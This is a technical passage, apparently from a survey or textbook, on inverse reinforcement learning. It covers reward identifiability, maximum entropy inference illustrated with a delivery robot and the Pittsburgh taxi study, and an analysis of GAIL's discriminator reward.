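The explanation comes from logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a classifier that outputs probabilities. For a single demonstration of E, the negative log-likelihood is

log(1 + exp(−w · (E − A)) + exp(−w · (E − B)))

Once the weights are large, the loss is almost exactly the sum of the two exponentials. Each exponential shrinks as the expert's lead over the corresponding alternative grows, so the alternative with the smallest lead soon accounts for nearly all of the remaining loss. Reducing the loss efficiently then requires increasing the smallest lead, which is the margin.

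Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved a result of this kind for classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights. If some weights classify every training example correctly, the direction of the solution tends to the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that plain gradient descent on the logistic loss tends to the same direction without a penalty, from any starting point, if the steps are small enough. Both papers extend the result to more than two classes. Their multi-class models have separate weights for each class and the delivery robot has one set of weights for all behaviors, but the argument about exponentials is the same.

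The direction of the weight vector converges very slowly. Soudry and colleagues proved that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t for almost all datasets. The direction can converge even more slowly when some of the closest examples contribute nothing to its final value. The delivery example is one of these exceptions, because A and B have equal amounts of carpet, so they tie for the smallest lead under (0, 1). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it.

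A wide margin is often useful in classification because a new example near an old one still gets the right label. Rosset and colleagues left open, however, whether margin-maximizing separators predict better than penalized ones. Here the margin separates the expert's route from the bare corridor, which is a perfectly good way to deliver a parcel. The likelihood reflects only that the expert did not take the corridor.

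The final direction also depends on the training method. Soudry and colleagues found that adding momentum to gradient descent makes no difference, but that Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, converges to a different direction. A method that raised the delivery weight twice as fast as the carpet weight would be equally compatible with the demonstration. It would also drive the loss to zero, and its robot would deliver. The choice of training algorithm can therefore determine which of the compatible rewards is learned, even if no one intended it to.

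### Penalties and tolerances

An obvious remedy is to keep the weights finite. Suppose the learner subtracts a penalty proportional to w_d² + w_c². At the best weights, each gradient is in proportion to its weight, which gives

w_c / w_d = 0.8(1 + exp(w_d))

This ratio is always above 1.6. No penalty strength makes delivery worth more than carpet, so the robot loiters at any setting.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's derivation assumes that the model gives every action some probability, an assumption that fails for an expert who never varies. As another remedy, they propose requiring the features to match only within a small tolerance. Ziebart and colleagues had pointed out in 2008 that allowing for uncertainty in the features amounts to penalizing the absolute values of the weights.

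With a tolerance of 0.1 in the delivery example, the model's average carpet must be at least 0.8, so E needs a probability of at least 0.875. Entropy is greatest when B and A share the rest equally, at 0.0625 each. The model's delivery rate is then 93.75%, which is within 0.1 of the expert's 100%, so the delivery constraint has no effect and its weight is exactly zero. The remedy keeps the weights finite, but the inferred reward, (0, 3.30), leaves out delivery, which is the feature that matters.

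### What variation adds

Now suppose that 45% of the demonstrated trips follow E, 45% follow B and 10% end in wandering. With three behaviors and two features, the model can match these shares exactly, and the weights follow from their ratios:

w_c = log(p_E / p_B) / 0.8 = log(1) / 0.8 = 0
w_d = log(p_B / p_A) = log(4.5) = 1.50

Maximum entropy inference gives the reward (1.50, 0), a multiple of the true reward, and a robot that plans with it delivers in the new building. E and B differ only in carpet, and the expert chose them equally often, so carpet gets zero weight. The failures keep the delivery weight finite because they show how much the expert favors delivering over wandering.

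The result changes quickly if the expert has a favorite route:

| Share of E, B, A | Weights (delivery, carpet) | New building |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | (1.50, 0) | deliver |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | (1.10, 0.87) | deliver |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | (0.69, 1.57) | loiter |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | (0, 2.60) | loiter |
| 99%, 1%, 0% | (grows without limit, 5.74) | deliver, after long training |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | (0, 5.73) | loiter |

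The model treats frequency as evidence of value. An expert that takes the carpeted route out of habit produces the same frequencies as one that likes carpet, so the formulas give both the same weights. In the last two rows, a single failure in a hundred trips reduces the delivery weight to zero, because the expert now wanders as often as it takes the bare corridor.

The weights also depend on how the designer counts paths. Suppose the map lists the bare corridor twice, once for each side of the hallway, and the expert's trips are still 45% carpet, 45% corridor and 10% wandering. Each version of the corridor now accounts for 22.5% of the trips, so E looks twice as popular as either. The weights become (0.81, 0.87) and the robot loiters, even though the expert and the building haven't changed.

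### The taxi study

The Pittsburgh data came from GPS units in the cabs of 25 Yellow Cab drivers, recorded over 12 weeks at all times of day. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Ziebart and colleagues matched the GPS points to the road network and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab stopped for long enough. They discarded about 30% of the trips because they were too short, circular or noisy. They used 20% of the remaining trips for training and 80% (7,403 trips) for testing.

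The road network had more than 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them. Each destination was a state where costs stopped. The drivers' weights were assumed to be the same for every destination, so trips all over the city could be used to learn them. The 22 features recorded miles driven by road type, by speed range and by number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight ahead to hard left. To make training faster, only a fixed class of reasonably good paths was considered. The choice of such a class can affect the weights, as the two-sided corridor shows.

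In the test, each model predicted the route of a trip from its start and destination. The table shows how much of the distance the predicted and actual routes shared, how many trips matched for at least 90% of their distance, and, for models that assign probabilities to routes, the average log probability of the actual routes.

| Model | Distance shared | Trips matched at 90% | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
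| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model was significantly better than the others on every measure. The action-based model, an earlier method, gives each turn a probability based on the cost of the best route after it. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share a first turn, the action-based model gives each first turn a probability of one half. The two routes that share a turn then get 25% each, and the third gets 50%. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

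Most of the improvement over maximum margin planning seems to come from using any probabilistic model, since the action-based model already gained about 4 of the 6.4 percentage points on the 90% measure. Better features helped at least as much. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues report in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that a version with features for time of day, accidents, construction and congestion matched 61.0% of trips, compared with 44.0% for the fastest route.

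*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* later extended the approach to networks with hundreds of millions of states. Its method uses an adjustable planning horizon to trade off the robustness of stochastic policies against the speed of an ordinary planner, which needs less computation. The paper reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide.

### Predicted routes and drivers' goals

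The taxi results are good evidence that drivers care about more than expected travel time. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites an earlier study in which 35% of 2,517 routes by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. The taxi results also show that costs learned from some trips help predict trips between other places, which a list of memorized routes could not do.

They are weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* describes the learned costs as the reasons for actions, but a cost on left turns could reflect delay, danger or habit. Many of the features are also correlated. For example, fast roads tend to have more lanes. If the city lowered the speed limit on a wide road, a model that attributed the road's appeal to its lanes would keep sending drivers there, while one that attributed it to speed would not. Both could have predicted the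 original trips equally well. The test trips came from the same road network as the training trips, so the study didn't test how the model would handle such a change.

The same weights also describe all 25 drivers. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip, no more than 8 picked the same route in any of six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. Only 6 students stuck with one route in all six. A single set of weights for a group this varied may not describe anyone in it, even if it predicts the group's routes fairly well.

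The intended product was a navigation device that recommends good routes. Because the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess, the researchers instead measured how well the model predicted drivers' routes. A model that copies a mistake most drivers make will score well on this measure but will also recommend that mistake.

A model can also predict well without a reward. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* includes a preliminary test on the daily activities of 12,248 people. The maximum entropy model used an average of 118.3 bits to encode a person's day. A simple model that predicted each activity from the one before used 122.6 bits, and one that treated all activities as equally likely used 1,200.9. The simple model therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement over equal likelihood without any account of people's goals.

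The taxi model did infer one kind of goal directly, the driver's destination. Given the first part of a trip, it judged each possible destination by how efficiently the route so far led there and how common that destination was. For example, a cab heading west was probably not going to the east side. In the 2008 test the model chose among five known destinations, so it would have assigned a driver going anywhere else to one of those five.

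## What perfect demonstrations can identify

The taxi study had a limited number of trips, and its drivers probably did not choose routes exactly as the model assumed. Suppose instead that the learner knows the demonstrator's probability for every action in every state, and the demonstrator follows the assumed model exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are still possible. They wanted to predict what agents do when conditions change, and they cite the Lucas critique from economics. It holds that people's decision rules shift when policy shifts, so a model that only reproduces past decisions can't forecast the effect of a new policy.

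### Every reward that fits one expert

Cao and colleagues study an expert that maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in maximum causal entropy inference. If the bonus has weight 1 (the temperature), the softened planning equations from that method apply. They give log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], so

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The learner knows π but not V, the expert's value function. Cao and colleagues proved that any function v can take its place. To see why, pick any v, define R by the formula, and let V be the true value function for that reward. Write g for the difference V − v. Putting R into V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)) makes most of the terms cancel, which leaves

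exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a | s) exp(γE[g(s′)])

The right side is an average of terms no larger than exp(γ · max g). At the state where g is largest, this means max g ≤ γ · max g, so max g is at most zero. The same argument at the state where g is smallest shows that min g is at least zero. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the expert's policy for this reward is π.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers undetermined, which are the values v(s), one for each state. Changing them changes the reward by potential shaping, with the average over next states taken in the training environment.

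This is much less freedom than an ordinary optimal expert leaves, because optimal behavior only yields inequalities that the reward must satisfy. Even the scale of the reward is fixed if the learner knows the temperature. But some important freedom remains, because an action's probability depends on its immediate reward plus the value of whatever follows, and no amount of data from one expert can separate the two.

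### Swapping the destinations

A small example without discounting shows the consequence. A robot makes two moves. Action a earns 1 and leads to room X, action b earns 0 and leads to room Y, and leaving either room earns 0 and ends the run. A shaped reward pays −2 for a, 0 for b, 3 for leaving X and 0 for leaving Y. Under both rewards, a run that starts with a totals 1 and a run that starts with b totals 0, so an entropy-regularized expert takes a about 73% of the time. A second version of the example swaps the destinations, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X.

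| Reward | a, b | Leaving X, leaving Y | Training totals for a, b | Swapped totals for a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Shaped | −2, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | −2, 3 |
| Destination | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Log probability | −0.31, −1.31 | 0, 0 | −0.31, −1.31 | −0.31, −1.31 |

A planner using the shaped reward now takes b, and the transfer loss is 1, the whole value of the task. In room X, the shaped reward corresponds to v = 3 and the true reward to v = 0.

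Preferring small numbers would rule out the shaped reward but not the destination reward, which also has small numbers and could easily be someone's actual goal. A robot rewarded for being in room X behaves in training exactly like one rewarded for taking action a, but after the swap the first robot should take b. The last row sets v to zero everywhere, which makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. A planner with this reward keeps doing what the expert did, which is right if the expert's reward was for the action and wrong if it was for the room.

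### What a second expert adds

Demonstrations from an expert in the swapped building would distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. An expert with the true reward would still take action a 73% of the time there, while one with the shaped reward would take action b more than 99% of the time.

In general, suppose two experts share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. The formula for R holds for both, with separate value functions. Setting the two versions equal gives a system of linear equations for those value functions. The solution is unique up to a constant if the following equation, required for every state and action, forces w₁ or w₂ to be constant:

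w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)]

The left side is a change to the reward that preserves the first expert's behavior, and the right side is one that preserves the second's. A change that preserves both experts' behavior must fit both forms. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if only a constant change fits both, and prove that the reward is then unique up to a constant.

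The definition is hard to check by inspection. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a rank test for it. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁P¹_a and I − γ₂P²_a side by side, where P¹_a and P²_a hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix, which has 2n columns if there are n states. The experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it has 2n − 1 linearly independent columns.

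Consider two rooms and two actions, stay and move, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. The stack is

0.5, 0, 0.1, 0
0, 0.5, 0, 0.1
1, −0.5, 1, −0.9
−0.5, 1, −0.9, 1

The matrix for these two experts has rank 3, which is 2 · 2 − 1, so they identify the reward even though they work in the same building. If both discount factors were 0.5, the right half of the matrix would repeat the left half and the rank would be only 2. A patient expert gives more weight to where an action leads, so comparing it with an impatient one separates the immediate reward from the value of what follows. Rolland and colleagues show that different discount factors are enough for two experts in the same building if the actions lead to sufficiently different places. This requires the stacked differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others to have rank n − 1, where n is the number of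 states.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In the two-room example, the difference in value between the rooms is a combination of the measured log probabilities divided by 2(γ₁ − γ₂). With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 the divisor has size 0.8, but with 0.5 and 0.51 it has size 0.02, so small errors in the probabilities become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, and Rolland and colleagues give a version of the test for estimated transition probabilities because small errors in those estimates can change the rank.

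### Gaps that more experts may or may not close

The swapped buildings fail the test. Suppose that leaving X or Y now returns the robot to the start, that the future is discounted, and that each room has one exit. With three states, the rank should be 5, but it is 4. The robot always alternates between the start and one of the rooms, so adding one constant to both actions at the start and a different constant to both exits does not change its choices in either building.

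A third building can remove this freedom. If a leads to X there but b leaves the robot at the start, the robot can avoid the exits, so the two constants affect its choice. For three experts, the test of Rolland and colleagues uses a larger stack and requires a rank of 3n − 1, which is 8 here. The three buildings reach that rank. A designer who only wants the robot to work in another building where it must alternate doesn't need the third expert. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which the experts' data are enough to train an optimal agent in a given new environment, even though the reward is not unique.

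Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the robot's actions. An expert may enjoy rain, but its behavior can't reveal this because it can't make it rain. The ambiguity is harmless while the robot can't affect the weather, but it could matter if the designer reused the reward for a robot that operates sprinklers.

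Assumptions about the reward can replace extra experts. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the test involves d weights instead of a separate number for every state and action, and a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. If the reward depends only on the state, one expert can be enough, which matters for some adversarial methods. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues require every state to be linked to every other, directly or through other states. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either in one move from the same place. In the alternating example, X and Y are linked, but the start isn't linked to either, so even a state-only reward has the spare constant.

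A deadline can also help. Suppose the expert has T steps, its reward is the same at every step, and the learner knows the reward for the final state. On the last step, the expert considers only the immediate reward and the known final reward, while on earlier steps it also considers later rewards. One expert approaching a deadline therefore supplies some of the same information as several experts with different discount factors. A deadline of at least d + 1 steps is enough to identify the reward up to a constant if outcomes are deterministic, the expert can stay in the starting state, and every other state is at most d moves from it. The learner needs many runs, though, because it has to estimate a separate policy for each step.

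### Choosing the environments

These results take the environments as given. Amin and Singh asked how quickly a learner could find the reward if it could design the environments itself. Their demonstrators are optimal and have rewards that depend only on the state, so the learner tries to recover the reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

If the learner can set any transition probabilities, it first runs a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or switch to the other. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can hold many such pairs, so the learner can find the best of d states in about log₂ d rounds. It finds the worst with a similar tournament.

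In each remaining state, the learner then lets the agent choose between staying there for good and taking a gamble that ends in the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise. On a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, an agent that accepts the gamble at α = 0.3 values its current state at no more than 0.7. The learner can estimate the value more closely by binary search on α, and can run the search for all states at once. The total number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

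Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for when the experimenter has only a limited collection of environments to choose from. This is the usual situation, since a maze, for example, usually can't let a mouse move from one corner to the opposite corner in a single step. At each turn, the learner chooses the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the feasible set, whichever remaining reward is the true one. If some strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction using at most n · ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the volume of all rewards considered at the start. The exact choice is too hard to compute, so in practice they sample environments and rewards.

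Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who brings the same background preferences to many tasks. For example, a driver cares about courtesy whether parking or changing lanes. Each task adds its own known reward to these preferences. When the machine chooses the tasks, it can offer two options in every state, staying or moving to a reference state worth 0, and vary a known bonus for staying. The person's choice in each state shows whether the unknown reward plus the bonus is above or below zero. Each demonstration halves the uncertainty about every state at once. For rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations bring every error below 0.01, however many states there are.

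The problem is harder when the tasks arrive in an order the machine doesn't control. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates only if the machine makes a mistake, meaning its policy falls short by more than ε. Amin and colleagues keep an ellipsoid containing the rewards still considered possible, and plan with the reward at its center. Each mistake rules out the rewards on one side of the center. If the reward is described by d unknown numbers, the machine makes at most 2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is about 1,065 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. In the worst case, any method must make at least a number of mistakes proportional to d · log(1/ε).

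This bound limits mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will learn the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the machine can copy one demonstration and learn little else about the person. It learns most from unusual tasks, where it is also most likely to fail.

### Which ambiguity matters for which use

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. To apply this test, Skalse and colleagues assumed unlimited data and worked out which changes to a reward leave each common kind of data unchanged.

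| What the learner observes | Changes it can't detect | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of a noisy expert | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average | Yes |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
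| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | In some environments, any change that keeps rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero | Not when outcomes are random |

The noisy expert in the table can be either entropy-regularized or Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational expert favors actions with higher value, calculated as though it would make no errors afterward.

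Error-free comparisons contain less information than noisy ones. If the temperature is 1, a person who prefers one run to another 73% of the time reveals a reward difference of 1, and a 99.3% preference reveals a difference of 5. A judge who never errs gives the same answer in both cases. A robot choosing between a safe option and a gamble needs to know how large these differences are, not just which run is better. But noise has this advantage only if the learner knows its exact form.

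Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that a noisy expert's policy determines how all policies rank in the same environment, while an optimal expert's policy generally doesn't, except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions. If a robot is trained on a reward inferred from an optimal expert and training stops before finding the best policy, the robot may therefore settle on a policy that ranks very low under the true reward.

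Every "yes" in the table assumes that the robot stays in the training environment. Suppose a training elevator stops at either of two floors with equal probability, and the reward can depend on where it stops. A reward of 500 for the first floor and −500 for the second averages zero, so the expert behaves as if both rewards were zero. In a building where the elevator stops at the first floor 51% of the time, the average reward is 10. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transitions differ between the two environments, an undetectable change to the reward can give it any average value in the new one.

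The result depends on allowing rewards to vary with the next state and to be arbitrarily large. If every reward must be between -10 and 10, the same change in the elevator shifts the average by at most 0.2. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't be changed this way, though it can still contain potential shaping, as in the swapped rooms.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

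So far, the demonstrator has followed the learner's model exactly, but people don't. Skalse and Abate note that people discount the future, and often treat risk, in ways that standard models don't capture. They asked which errors in the model leave the inferred reward usable.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality gets the optimal policies right exactly when the real demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. This condition is fairly generous, since the exact pattern of mistakes doesn't matter, but it requires equally good actions to be equally common. For example, if an expert usually takes a carpeted route out of habit, the learner will infer that an equally good bare corridor is worse. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the temperature. The same is true for the entropy-regularized model. A learner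 that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a demonstrator discounts by 0.91 but the learner assumes 0.9. Shaping with a potential of 1,000 in one room adds 910 for entering it and subtracts 1,000 a step later. These amounts cancel for the demonstrator, so it behaves the same with or without the shaping, and the learner returns the same answer in both cases. But at a discount of 0.9, the subtraction counts for only 900, so entering the room yields a net gain of 10, and the same answer can't be right for both the shaped and unshaped rewards.

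Skalse and Abate quantify this with a distance between rewards, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Some pairs of rewards that produce the same demonstrations are at distance 1 if the discount factor changes even slightly. Any reward inferred from those demonstrations is then at least 0.5 away from one of the pair.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, including rewards with enormous potentials, so they don't show that a small mistake about the discount factor usually ruins the result. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can lead to a badly wrong reward, but they acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. They cite an empirical study by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of human behavior sometimes caused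 large errors and better models reduced them. This study is more encouraging than the theorems, although any model of human behavior will have some errors.

The learner can also be wrong about what the demonstrator was able to do. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed that such mistakes can be catastrophic. For instance, if the bare corridor was locked during the delivery, the expert's use of the carpeted route is no evidence of a preference for carpet, but a learner that believes the corridor was open will treat it as evidence.

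### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a learner can't infer a demonstrator's goals and mistakes together by choosing the simplest explanation of both.

They split an explanation of behavior into a reward and a planner, which is a rule for turning rewards into actions. A planner can be rational, biased or even perverse. For any behavior and any reward whatever, some planner turns that reward into that behavior, so observations alone rule out no reward. Three of these pairs are especially simple:

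- The planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior, and the reward is zero.
- The planner is fully rational, and the reward pays 1 for every action the demonstrator takes and 0 for every other action.
- The planner is fully anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, and the reward charges 1 for every action the demonstrator takes and 0 for every other action.

Depending on the pair, the delivery expert wants nothing, wants to make exactly the movements it makes, or hates every movement it makes.

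A preference for simplicity doesn't eliminate the degenerate pairs of reward and planner, because each takes only a few more lines to describe than the behavior itself. The sensible explanation, with the expert's real goals and biases, also has to generate the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. It is probably longer, because it also records which actions were mistakes. Skalse and Abate summarize the result as an impossibility theorem. A learner that fits the reward and the planner together and prefers joint simplicity will always have degenerate solutions available.

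Observing the demonstrator in more environments doesn't help either if the planner is unknown. It does help in the theorem of Cao and colleagues, but that theorem assumes a fixed, known planner. An unknown planner could be a list of what the demonstrator does in each environment, and such a list is compatible with any reward.

All the planner-reward pairs predict the same behavior, but people who infer a reward usually want to give it to a better planner. With the first of the three rewards above, that planner could do anything. With the second, it would copy the demonstrator exactly, including every mistake, and with the third, it would do the opposite of what the demonstrator did. A possible objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which nobody concludes, even though a degenerate division of observations into laws and starting conditions could put everything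 into the starting conditions. That comparison is fair for prediction, but it doesn't cover giving the reward to a better planner.

Another reply is to bring in information from outside the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the learner needs assumptions about how goals relate to actions, which observation can't supply. These assumptions needn't be very detailed. By Skalse and Abate's result for the Boltzmann model, a learner can recover the optimal policies if people take the best action more often than any other, even without a full account of human error. A learner could also study people's mistakes on tasks where it knows the goal, then apply what it learns to other tasks. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that people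 make the same kinds of mistakes when the learner doesn't know their goals.

### Selecting by sparsity or size

Some researchers have recently used an explicit preference to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study demonstrators whose goals change over time, like the snake whose target kept moving. When the reward can differ at each step, the value function can also be chosen freely at each step, so many sequences of rewards fit the same demonstrations. They select the one in which the reward changes the fewest times.

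Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. It extends the last stretch as far back as a single reward can explain the behavior, then starts a new stretch. The reward chosen for one stretch doesn't limit how far back the preceding stretch can extend, because adding the same potential throughout that preceding stretch compensates for any difference in value at its end. The algorithm provably finds the smallest number of reward changes in polynomial time. It also finds when they occur, whereas Zhu and colleagues had to supply those times for the snake. Shehab and colleagues also approximately solve the harder problem of finding rewards built from as few features as possible when the features are unknown.

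In grid tests, rewards inferred with a preference for few changes were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. This preference is reasonable for a demonstrator with a short list of goals. If the demonstrator's priorities drift a little at every step, the method will represent that drift as a few sudden changes.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) instead choose the reward in Cao and colleagues' formula with the smallest average square over the states and actions the expert visits. Because this reward is unique, they can prove bounds on how far an estimate from limited data will be from it. They first estimate the expert's policy and then compute the reward. For their practical algorithm, they separately bound the errors from estimating the policy, approximating the transitions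 and solving the resulting equations step by step. They state that the rule selects a representative reward and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

In the two-room example without discounting, the same rule assigns about 0.13 each to action a and to leaving X, and −0.37 each to action b and to leaving Y. The smallest reward splits the credit evenly because the data can't show whether the expert likes the action or the room. When the destinations are swapped, a and b both total −0.23, so the reward gives no basis for choosing between them, whether the expert actually liked the action or the room.

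## Adversarial imitation learning

Adversarial imitation learning takes its reward from a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's. This reward changes as the learner improves, so the final reward depends on the learner as well as the expert. By contrast, a preference for sparse or small rewards stays the same throughout training.

Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the standard version, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. GAIL resembles Abbeel and Ng's margin problem, where the weights separate the expert from the policies found so far. But GAIL uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features, and it compares the expert only with the current policy.

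### How GAIL works

Ho and Ermon started from maximum causal entropy inference and let the reward be any function of state and action. Their main result concerns the occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a), the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. Each policy has its own occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's has copied the expert. They proved that inferring a reward under a penalty ψ, then planning with that reward, produces the policy that minimizes

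ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

where H(π) is the policy's causal entropy and ψ* is a measure of mismatch that follows from the penalty. The penalty on rewards therefore determines how the learner measures its distance from the expert. With no penalty, the learner has to match the expert exactly. If the penalty allows only weighted sums of features with weights of length at most 1, the mismatch is Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations.

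Exact matching is impractical, because a few recorded runs leave most state-action pairs with a count of zero and the learner would have to avoid them all. Weighted sums have the opposite problem, since they may be too simple to describe the expert. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that leads to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. A discriminator can estimate it from samples. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two sides the other way round.) Training looks for the policy that minimizes, and the discriminator that maximizes,

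E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning with the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), limiting how far the policy can change in one step.

GAIL imitates experts well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, using recorded runs of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the simulated robots, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of runs. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it equaled the expert every time, while behavior cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one simple arm task. GAIL's main drawback is that it needed about as many steps in the environment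 as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

### The reward when the learner succeeds

The best discriminator for a given learner has a simple formula. Scale both occupancy measures so that they sum to 1. Each state-action pair then contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) to the discriminator's objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D) = 0, so D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π)

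The formula compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state-action pair. If the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 on every pair they visit, so every step has a reward of −log(1/2), about 0.69. On pairs that neither visits, both terms of the objective are zero, so D can take any value. A perfectly successful run of GAIL therefore ends with a degenerate reward that is the same for every pair in the demonstrations.

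The delivery robot shows how the information is lost. Suppose the expert takes the carpeted route E on 45% of trips, takes the bare corridor B on 45%, and wanders (A) on the other 10%. Maximum entropy inference recovered a multiple of the true reward from these shares. Now suppose a discriminator classifies whole trips. The last column of the table gives its log odds, log(D/(1 − D)), as weights on the two features plus a constant. The log odds rank trips in the same order as GAIL's reward.

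| Learner's share of E, B, A | D for E, B, A | Weights (delivery, carpet) |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.57, 0.57, 0.23 | (1.50, 0) |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.53, 0.53, 0.33 | (0.81, 0) |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | (0, 0) |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.48, 0.48, 0.83 | (−1.69, 0) |

When the learner chooses at random, the discriminator gives the maximum entropy reward. The delivery weight then shrinks to zero as the learner catches up with the expert. In the bottom row, the learner wanders less than the expert, so a wandering trip probably came from the expert, and the reward penalizes delivery. This reward is useful for imitation because it pushes the learner back toward the expert's habits, including its failures, but it describes the task incorrectly.

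Training rarely reaches an exact match, but the reward can become nearly flat anyway. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL on a simulated version of their robot for Klask, a two-player tabletop game with magnetic pegs and a ball. They then varied only the distance between peg and ball in expert transitions and recorded the discriminator's output. The output fell with every increase in distance, which matches good play. But it only ranged from 0.50 to 0.52, so the reward, −log(1 − D), varied by only about 0.05 per step. The trained agent drifted passively toward the center of the board.

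The narrow range may not have caused the bad play. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 meters per second, while GAIL could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. They still think such a discriminator could help find features worth including in a hand-written reward.

### Episode length and the sign of the reward

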